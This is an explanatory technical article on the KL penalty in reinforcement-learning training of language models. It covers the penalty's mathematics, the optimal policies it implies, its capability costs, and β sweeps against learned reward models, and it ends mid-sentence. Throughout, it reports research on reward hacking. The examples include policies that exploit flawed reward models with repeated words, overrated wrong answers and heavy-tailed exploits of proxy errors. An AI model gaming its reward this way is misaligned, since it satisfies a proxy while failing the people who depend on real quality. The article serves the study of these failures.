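# The capability cost of the KL penalty in language-model training, and how its strength is chosen

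## What the KL penalty does and what it might cost

Developers subtract the KL penalty from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. The penalty grows as the model's responses drift from those of the starting model, and a coefficient, β, sets its strength. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to language models trained on human judgements, taking the idea from earlier work on sequence generation and dialogue. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to enhance learning. Several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents also omit it. Those developers evidently think the penalty reduces capability. Others keep it because they think it protects capability, and both groups can be right because they are talking about different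 capabilities.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The product of the chosen tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution over possible responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. Training samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

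### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model that imitates human judgement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. They then trained the policy to raise that number using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

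The number is a proxy reward, the score that training maximises. It stands in for the true reward, which here is roughly how good a careful reader would find the answer. Nobody can compute the true reward directly, so some experimenters use a fixed "gold" reward model in its place, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward but the true reward stays the same or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the worse case, in which more proxy reward strictly means less true reward.

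When a task has a checkable answer, developers can do without the reward model. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and reasoning problems with a program that extracts the final answer, compares it with the known solution, and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This kind of reward, called a verifiable reward, is much harder to exploit than a learned model, but it is still a proxy, since a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning also scores 1. It also works for fewer problems. Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice and proof problems because their program could not score them well.

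### The objective, and what a nat of drift looks like

With the penalty included, training maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy π produces, and r(x, y) is the proxy reward, so E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward over prompts and responses. The reference policy, π_ref, is a model that stays fixed while π trains. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it is most often the instruction-tuned model from which training begins, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint of the reinforcement learning run. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

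At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.1 units of reward for each nat of drift. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 before setting β to 0.1 for one summarisation task and 0.03 for another.

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses: A, a plausible wrong answer; B, an admission of ignorance; and C, the right answer. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After some training the policy gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The divergence is

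0.2 · ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) = −0.220 − 0.081 + 1.075 = 0.774 nats.

Nearly all of it comes from C, which the policy now favours and the reference thought unlikely. Abandoning a response that the reference liked costs little in itself; the expensive move is to put probability where the reference put almost none. If the policy went all the way and always answered C, the divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.303 nats. With a reward of 1 for C and 0 for the others, the objective ranks the three policies differently as β changes:

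| Policy | Average reward | KL (nats) | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.5 | J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unchanged | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.10** |
| Partly shifted toward C | 0.6 | 0.774 | 0.52 | **0.21** | −0.17 |
| Always C | 1.0 | 2.303 | **0.77** | −0.15 | −1.30 |

At β = 1 the best of these three options is to learn nothing, even though the reward is perfectly accurate and the policy answers correctly only one time in ten. (A formula gives the best of all possible policies at each β, and it would move a little even here.)

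A policy that produces only responses that together had probability p under the reference, and keeps their relative odds, has diverged from it by ln(1/p) nats. One nat therefore corresponds to keeping 37% of the reference's output, which could be the 37% most likely to score well. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to reach 6 nats when they trained a model to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats when they trained it to write cheerful text, equivalent to keeping about 1 response in 400 and 1 in 22,000. Their continuations were only 24 tokens long, so 10 nats comes to about 0.4 per token. Divergence adds up along a response, so a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens would reach 10 nats at an average of 0.001 nats per token.

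In practice, training code samples a response instead of summing over all possible ones. It then computes the response's log-probability under both models and takes the difference token by token, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. The penalty on a single sample can be negative, which acts as a small bonus. In the example above, a policy that produces A gets a penalty of ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1.

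PPO also clips each update to keep the new policy close to the previous one, and readers can easily confuse this with the KL penalty. Clipping limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still move the policy far from its fixed starting point, and the KL penalty limits that distance. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) treats both as KL penalties, each measured from a different policy. A run with β = 0 usually still uses clipping, as Hu and colleagues did when they trained without a KL penalty.

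### Why developers add it

Papers tend to give the reasons for using a KL penalty in one line. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists more stable results, fluent text and less reward hacking.

A reward model learns from human comparisons of responses, mostly ones written by the starting model or its close relatives, so its scores are informative for text of that kind. If the policy drifts far enough from the starting model, the scores become unreliable, and training reinforces responses that the reward model scores too highly. The KL penalty limits this reward hacking by discouraging the drift. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives this as one of two purposes of the penalty. The other is to keep the policy exploring by discouraging it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

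It is unclear how much the penalty protects against a flawed reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits how far a flawed proxy can lead the policy, but the policy still maximises that proxy within the smaller space. The argument for the penalty is also weaker when the reward is verifiable. A program that checks an answer against a known solution does not become less accurate because the response looks unfamiliar, and Lambert says the penalty now plays a smaller role because the risk of overoptimization is lower.

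The KL penalty helps keep a model's text fluent. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without it, the model wrote strings of disconnected words such as "easily easily easily!", which their sentiment classifier scored highly. They had asked human labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so in that experiment it was part of how they defined the task. The penalty did nothing to make the content good. When a coding error flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty, the resulting model wrote natural language that was as offensive as possible. The penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* points out that if the reference sometimes produces bad outputs, so will the policy that maximises the penalised reward, and eliminating them means accepting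 a lower penalised reward.

Reports conflict on whether the penalty is needed to keep training stable. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on verifiable rewards. They used the penalty to stabilise the first stage of reinforcement learning, then removed it in the second because they judged it would restrict exploration needlessly. Hu and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion parameters without it and saw no instability. The difference may be due more to the rest of the set-up than to the penalty. Hu and colleagues made exactly one policy update per batch of fresh responses, while Tang and colleagues were dealing with small numerical mismatches between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Lambert thinks such mismatches are now the main source of trouble in long tool-using tasks, and a penalty on distance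 from the starting model does not address them directly. His team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and settled on β = 0.

### Three costs that need separate accounts

That result combines a benefit with a cost, and "cost" itself can mean several things.

One loss is the improvement on the trained task that a weaker penalty would have allowed. In the table above, a developer who sets β at 0.5 and ends with the partly shifted policy gets 0.4 less average reward than by always answering C. Ziegler and colleagues measured this tradeoff on their sentiment task, where policies that moved further from the reference scored higher but wrote less natural text. Those scores are proxy reward, and a developer loses nothing by forgoing proxy reward where it has stopped tracking quality. The loss is harder to dismiss on tasks with checkable answers. The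 survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a comparison by the Skywork-OR1 project in which the penalty pulled the policy back almost to its reference and scores on AIME24, a mathematics competition, levelled off. It also names two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still reported large gains.

The KL penalty may slow learning without lowering the level a run eventually reaches. Lambert quotes the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese model, as removing the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", which is a claim about speed and not about the final level. Experiments that stop both runs after the same number of steps cannot show whether the penalised run would eventually have caught up. On an artificial sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best reward attainable at each level of KL divergence. After two million training episodes their policies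 were well short of it, but longer training closed most of the gap. The shorter runs alone would therefore have understated the reward attainable at a given divergence.

The KL penalty also requires more hardware, because the reference policy has to sit in memory and score every response. According to *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), the simplest arrangement doubles GPU memory and adds a forward pass per step. That figure comes from fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, where developers can avoid most of this overhead by computing the reference's outputs once and storing them. They can't do this in reinforcement learning, which produces new responses at every step. However, RLHF pipelines already hold several models, so the reference adds proportionally less. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy, the reward model and the value function (a network that predicts the reward to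 come) were all the same size. The reference is a fourth network and, like the reward model, needs no training during this stage. The relative burden is heavier with verifiable rewards, where there may be no reward model. These hardware demands limit the model's capability only by taking up resources that could have been used for more training.

### Two meanings of "alignment tax"

Discussions of these costs often use the phrase "alignment tax", which broadly means capability lost because a model is trained to be aligned. Ouyang and colleagues use it in two ways. In their results, they compare the model before and after RLHF and find that the trained model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension) and French-to-English translation. That loss is forgetting, the decline of abilities that the model already had and that training did not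 target. In their discussion, the term means any additional cost of aligning a model, and they worry that people will prefer a more capable unaligned model. There they are comparing two models that a developer might build or a customer might choose.

The KL penalty can push these two quantities in opposite directions. Suppose a model scores 70 on reading and 40 on mathematics before it is trained on mathematics. After training, it scores 60 on reading and 65 on mathematics with a weak penalty, or 68 and 55 with a strong one. The strong penalty reduces the loss in reading from 10 points to 2, but leaves the model 10 points lower in mathematics than the weak penalty would. Reporting only that the penalty reduces the alignment tax, or only that it imposes one, omits one of these effects.

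The actual tradeoff can be worse than in this example. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to repair the benchmark losses, the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Anchoring to the original GPT-3 instead of the instruction-tuned version gave similar results, which suggests that the problem wasn't just that the reference model had already lost some abilities during instruction tuning. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better, with little loss of reward, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on both benchmarks and on translation. These results come from one family of models from 2022, trained on a learned reward, and other settings may well behave differently.

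How much capability is lost to the KL penalty, when forgone gain, delay and forgetting are counted separately? How do developers set β, given that Ziegler and colleagues found that the same value could lead to quite different divergences across random seeds? And does competition between developers push β down? Ouyang and colleagues predicted that incentives would work against a technique with a high tax, warning that it "might not see adoption". Many recipes later dropped the penalty, which fits that prediction but fits equally well with the explanation that verifiable rewards made the penalty less necessary.

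## What the mathematics says about the cost

For any bounded reward and any β above zero, an exact formula gives the policy that maximises the penalised objective, and so how much the penalty would reduce reward even if training were perfect. On tasks with a checkable answer, this loss is close to zero when β is 0.1 or below, unless the model almost never succeeds before training. If penalised runs on these tasks still lose a lot of reward, the loss must come mostly from how training proceeds or from what the network can represent.

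### The best policy at a given β

Fix one prompt. The reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into a single average:

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

The denominator is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. These products do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

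π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on the policy. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and traces the objective to work on optimal control that predates its use for language models.

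In the earlier three-response example, the reference gave the right answer, C, a probability of 0.1, and leaving the reference unchanged scored higher at β = 1 than either of the two bolder policies. The formula gives a slightly better policy. It multiplies C's probability by e and rescales, which raises C to 0.23 and the objective from 0.10 to 0.16. At β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and C rises to 0.9996. A and B keep their two-to-one odds at both values of β because responses with equal rewards get equal factors.

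Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimal policy is the posterior. β sets how strongly the evidence counts, and halving β squares exp(r/β), as if the same evidence had arrived twice. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, apply the idea to alignment, treating penalised fine-tuning as another way, besides prompting, to condition a model that predicts text.

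In the Bayesian reading, training can reduce capability in two ways. The target distribution can be wrong, because the reward is bad or β is badly chosen, or training can fail to reach the right target. Only the first problem comes from the objective. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little help in choosing hyperparameters such as β.

### How much reward each nat buys

Lowering β moves the optimal policy along the reward–KL frontier, the highest reward attainable at each divergence from the reference. Every optimal policy lies on this frontier, because a policy with the same divergence and more reward would have a higher value of the objective J.

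Write R for the optimal policy's average reward, K for its divergence and λ for 1/β. A standard result, which Dymetman sets out for bounded rewards, is that R grows with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the optimal policy. Differentiating the divergence gives the same rate multiplied by λ:

dR/dλ = Var(r),  dK/dλ = λ · Var(r),  so dR/dK = 1/λ = β

The slope of the frontier at the optimum is therefore β. Because β falls as the policy drifts further, the frontier is concave, and each additional nat adds less reward than the one before. This limits the forgone gain. If a run has reached the optimum at β = 0.01, each additional nat could add at most 0.01 to the average reward, so ten more nats would raise the success rate on a pass/fail task by at most ten percentage points.

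Close to the reference, the frontier has a simple shape. Let σ² be the variance of the reward under the reference policy. For small λ, the gain in reward is about λσ² and the divergence is about λ²σ²/2. Eliminating λ gives

gain ≈ √(2 · σ² · KL)

A small initial drift from the reference model raises the reward a lot relative to the divergence, but doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. This relation holds at any distance if the reward is exactly normally distributed under the reference model. In that case, a gain of one standard deviation requires a divergence of half a nat, a gain of two requires 2 nats, and a gain of four requires 8.

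This accounts for part of a pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained. They cite an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training. But the derivation covers only optimal policies, and a policy partway through training may not be optimal. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if the reward has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under some normal distribution, then a square-root curve is an upper bound on the gain. The constant in that bound can be larger than the variance.

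Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the bound with an exact expression. Under the optimal policy, log(π*/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z. Averaging this over π* and then over π_ref, and subtracting, gives

gain = β · [ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*) ]

They present this as disproving the square-root rule. The two results agree for small drifts, because the two divergences are then nearly equal. The results differ more for larger drifts, especially when success is rare. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, the square-root formula predicts a gain of about 18 percentage points from 1.6 nats of drift, while the exact frontier allows 49.

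The same paper shows how to estimate the whole frontier before any training. A developer samples responses from the reference model, scores them, and reweights the sample by exp(r/β) for each β of interest. The method can't measure large drifts. With n samples per prompt, the estimated divergence can't exceed ln n, because the most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on the highest-scoring response. A thousand samples per prompt allow estimates up to about 7 nats, and reaching 10 nats would take more than 22,000.

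### Tasks scored pass or fail

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reweighting multiplies the probability of every right answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the rest alone before rescaling. Its effect is simplest in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Dymetman's formulas for this case reduce to

optimal log-odds of success = reference log-odds + 1/β

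The table applies this to models with different starting success rates.

| Success rate of the reference | Optimum at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.007% | 0.15% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 13% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | 99.995% |

At β = 1 the penalty severely limits improvement. For a model that starts with a 1% success rate, the optimal policy succeeds only 2.7% of the time, compared with 99.6% at β = 0.1. The optimal policy succeeds half the time when the starting rate is about exp(−1/β), which is 0.7% at β = 0.2 and 0.0045%, or one success in 22,000 attempts, at β = 0.1. This approximation is rough for large rates, and at β = 1 it gives 37% when the exact figure is 27%. For a model with starting rate p, the penalty on perfect success is at least β · ln(1/p).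 With p = 1% and β = 0.1, that is 0.46, less than half the reward for a right answer.

The shift also depends on the scale of the reward. If the grading program gives −1 for failure instead of 0, the gap between right and wrong doubles and the shift becomes 2/β. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for verifiable rewards, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a 1% success rate, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it makes the reward roughly ten times larger relative to the penalty.

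Because the effect of β depends so much on the starting rate, Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target success rate and calculate β from it. A 90% target requires a β of 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Developers can estimate the starting rate by running the checker on a batch of the reference's responses. But a training set mixes easy and hard problems, and any single β implies a different target for each.

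### Why a small β might still cost something

The starting rates at which β = 0.1 limits success are so low that training without a penalty would struggle there as well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses to each. That works out at about 34 responses per problem over the whole run. On a problem that the model solves once in 22,000 attempts, the expected number of successes is 0.0015, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. Only learning carried over from other problems could raise the rate. When that happens the limit does start to matter, because the penalty still measures distance from the original reference, however much the model has improved since. (Resetting the reference during training removes this limit.)

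On problems the model can already solve occasionally, the optimal policy loses almost no performance when β is small, so any large loss must arise during training, before the policy reaches that optimum. The formulas give an idea of the size of this loss. Along the frontier, the penalty cancels a share of the learning signal equal to β times the log-odds gained so far. The share is zero at the start, when the policy and the reference are identical. For a model that starts at a 1% success rate and trains at β = 0.1, the share reaches 46% at a success rate of 50%, and 92% at a success rate of 99%.

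In a simple model, a learner has one adjustable number, its log-odds of success on a single problem, and raises it by plain gradient ascent. Starting from 1%, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 makes reaching 90% take about 30% longer and reaching 99% take about four times as long. With β = 0.01, reaching 99% takes only 5% more steps. The learner spends most of its time near the low starting rate, where the penalty is still weak. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same slow start in a model of GRPO without a penalty. Progress there is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, where p is the failure rate, so it is about 127 times slower at 1% success than at 50%. A run on hard problems that stops early will therefore show low scores with or without a penalty.

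The penalty could reduce capability much more in a real network than in this learner. The ideal policy changes only how often right answers appear, and moving from 1% to certainty takes 4.6 nats. A network that learns to solve problems also changes its phrasing, its length and its habits on unrelated steps, and the penalty applies to all of these changes. If a long response picks up 10 nats of incidental drift, the penalty on that drift is as large as the reward for a right answer at β = 0.1, and a hundredth of that reward at β = 0.001. Dymetman distinguishes a misspecification gap, where the network can't represent the ideal policy, from an optimisation gap, where training fails to find the best policy the network can represent. The pass/fail formula shows only that the capability loss doesn't come from the ideal optimum, so either gap could still be causing it.

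Monteiro Paes and colleagues partly tested this by estimating the frontier for two tasks, safe responses and summarisation, and comparing it with checkpoints from PPO and GRPO training. They also tried best-of-N, which involves no training: it samples N responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N came close to the frontier, while PPO and GRPO got substantially less reward than the frontier allows at the same divergence. Much of the trained policies' drift from the reference therefore added no reward, which supports looking for the capability loss in training. But both tasks used reward models, and the comparison doesn't measure how much of the shortfall would remain at β = 0. Comparing runs with and without the penalty on reasoning tasks is the more direct test.

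In theory, the penalty may also make learning easier. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions. With the penalty, the number of samples it needs to come within ε of the best achievable value is proportional to 1/ε, compared with the usual 1/ε² without one. However, they measure ε against the penalised objective rather than raw reward, and the number of samples in the 1/ε guarantee also grows in proportion to 1/β. The setting is also small, with a table entry for every state and action, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

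### A small penalty compared with none

On pass/fail tasks, the optimal policies at a very small β and at zero both succeed essentially every time, but they can differ in which right answers they give. With no penalty, every policy that always succeeds earns the same reward, whether it repeats one memorised solution or uses a hundred. Any β above zero breaks the tie. As β shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the relative odds of its right answers unchanged. This model has the smallest divergence from the reference of any policy that never fails.

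His illustration has five possible responses, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are correct. The filtered model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, at a divergence of 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives the first response is also always correct, but its divergence is 2.30 nats. The filtered model therefore scores 1.61 · β higher after the KL penalty. At β = 0.001 the difference is only 0.0016 of reward, which is a very weak training signal.

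Rad and colleagues group a model's responses into strategies and track their probabilities under GRPO. Without a KL penalty, the correct strategy that was most likely at the start gains on the other correct ones until it takes over completely. Cheng and colleagues reach the same result with a different mathematical model, in which the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. As a positive β approaches zero, the surviving strategies keep the relative odds that the base model gave them, whereas at exactly zero the policy collapses onto the most likely valid ones. For example, if the base model solves a problem by algebra 6% of the time and by exhaustive search 4% of the time, the policy approaches a 60/40 split when β is vanishingly small but uses algebra every time when β is zero.

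This narrowing matters for pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled answers, and for any later use that needs a strategy training has eliminated. Cheng and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on mathematics, using 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct solution routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Success within 1,024 attempts often fell too, particularly in mathematics, but it rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded. These comparisons did not vary β, so they show that narrowing occurs but not that a penalty would prevent it.

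A small penalty may not prevent collapse, and can even lead to it, when the network cannot represent the filtered model. Only a network that can represent the filtered model is sure to approach it as β shrinks. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three tokens that count as right when the first and last match. His policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot match the filtered model. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on just one of the nine right answers. Once β is small enough, small gains in success outweigh large losses of variety. In the five-response illustration, he compares a policy that succeeds 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered model with a lopsided one that succeeds 98% of the time. Based on his figures, the lopsided policy scores higher on the objective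 at any β below about 0.064.

Training may not find the filtered model even when the network can represent it. When Dymetman removed the restriction on the last token, gradient ascent at small β still collapsed, because early updates pushed so strongly toward success that the policy settled on a single answer before it could spread out. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. This suggests starting with a stronger penalty and then relaxing it, although the evidence comes from a model with 27 possible outputs.

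Whatever the value of β, the optimal policy gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference does, as Hao and colleagues note, so it cannot add responses that the reference never produces. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) conclude in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that a method whose target reweights a frozen reference can preserve or rebalance existing kinds of behaviour but can't add new ones. Removing the penalty does not lift this restriction in practice. Language models give almost every sequence some tiny probability, so the practical limit is whether training ever samples the response. In the analysis of Rad and colleagues, a success rate of zero stays at zero even without a penalty.

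### When the reward is wrong

The analysis so far assumes that a higher reward means a better policy. A proxy reward contains errors, and the formula exponentiates them with the rest of the score, so it gives more weight to whatever the proxy scores highly, even where the score is wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap in true reward between training on the proxy and training on the true reward grows as the proxy's errors get larger and as β falls. A weaker penalty therefore allows more improvement in true reward where the proxy is right and more damage where it is wrong.

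For pass/fail rewards, the effect of checker errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. If a checker makes independent mistakes each time but accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to the difference between the two acceptance rates. This has the same effect on the optimum as a larger β. Rad and colleagues find that, without a KL penalty, such noise slows training but does not change where it ends, as long as the difference stays positive. Systematic errors are worse because no choice of β changes the ratio of right answers to wrong answers that pass. If the reference model gives a right answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer that passes the tests another 1% of the time, the optimal policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. At small β, the proxy reward approaches 1 while the policy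 is right only half the time.

Unbounded rewards allow a more extreme failure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but a true reward no better than the reference's.

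A policy can raise its average proxy reward by very occasionally producing a response that the proxy greatly overrates. Suppose that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t² under the reference, so that errors above a million occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that raises their frequency to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward, with a divergence under 0.0002 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, making errors above a million that frequent would require a divergence of about 10 nats. In the first case, which is heavy-tailed, the total Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite at every β, so no optimal policy exists. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because the policies that exploit the error barely diverge from the reference.

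With light tails, the result reverses. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues note that independence probably fails in practice. When they examined two open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, including those that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would greatly overrate. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by a few hundredths of a point. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and findings from two models from 2024 or earlier may not hold for later ones.

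The theorem also proves only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics, and they think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would grow together, possibly with real improvement. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence to a fixed limit or steer it toward a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy trained this way can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses. A bounded reward, such as a pass/fail check, prevents the catastrophic case.

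## Sweeps of β against learned reward models

Weakening the KL penalty can make a language model better or worse, because a learned reward model becomes unreliable when the policy drifts too far. Researchers have tested this by training the same model at several values of β and judging the results by something other than the training reward. Intermediate values have usually worked best, since response quality collapsed at very small values and the policy gained little from training at very large ones.

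### How to measure a frontier

To trace a reward–KL frontier, experimenters train a model several times with different values of β. Each trained policy answers prompts held out from training, and the experimenters use these responses to calculate the average reward and estimate the KL divergence. They plot each policy with divergence on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, and the upper edge of the points is the measured frontier. Ideally they do several runs at each β, because Ziegler and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change the divergence a lot.

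In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured a frontier for a small task in which GPT-2-large continued film reviews and a classifier scored how positive they were. Their method, DPO, uses the formula for the optimal policy to turn preference comparisons into an ordinary training loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They compared it with PPO and other methods in 22 runs with different settings. They set target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO. They evaluated the policies every 100 steps, so each run added a series of points to the graph.

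DPO earned the highest reward at every divergence, even compared with PPO runs that trained directly on the classifier's scores. DPO and PPO maximise the same objective, so the gap must come from how well each method optimises it. This agrees with the evidence in the previous section that PPO falls short of the best attainable frontier. However, the comparison used only about four settings per method. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) found no comparable gap between PPO and its own method, which estimates the value of each possible next token. When the researchers varied the penalty coefficient on a summarisation task and a dialogue task, the two methods' frontiers were very similar, and most of the differences looked like noise.

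Whether the KL penalty appears to help or hurt can depend on what the vertical axis measures. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* plots the reward model's score on new prompts. This tests whether a policy has merely memorised its training prompts, but it doesn't detect reward hacking, because a policy can exploit the reward model's errors on new prompts too. The optimal policy's score on this axis always rises as β falls, so the penalty appears only to reduce performance. A developer who tuned β by proxy reward would keep lowering it until training became unstable. If the axis shows true quality instead, the model can get worse once β falls below some point.

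Rafailov and colleagues could plot true reward because they had defined it as the classifier's score. This allows a clean comparison of algorithms, but a higher score doesn't guarantee a better review, since Ziegler and colleagues found that such classifiers can score nonsense highly. For summarisation and dialogue, which had no such reward function, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare responses. They did not meaningfully tune DPO's β for summarisation.

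### The gold reward experiment

Tracking true quality throughout training is expensive if people have to judge every sample, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 against each proxy and recorded the gold score during training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that a small model imitating a large one stands in for a large model imitating human judgement.

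In one of their examples, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the best of n responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It picked "A sponge" from 10 responses and a description of a tornado from 100. The tornado response had a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average gold score over many prompts followed a smooth curve, rising at first and later falling as n increased.

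Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to these curves. They set the starting policy's score to 0 and measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d · (a − b · ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. The paper calls them α and β, but its β is not the penalty coefficient. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b how fast the proxy stops being a useful guide. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 responses per prompt, a divergence of about 6 nats, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula comes from runs without a KL penalty. It probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

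The gold score peaks where the derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n this gives
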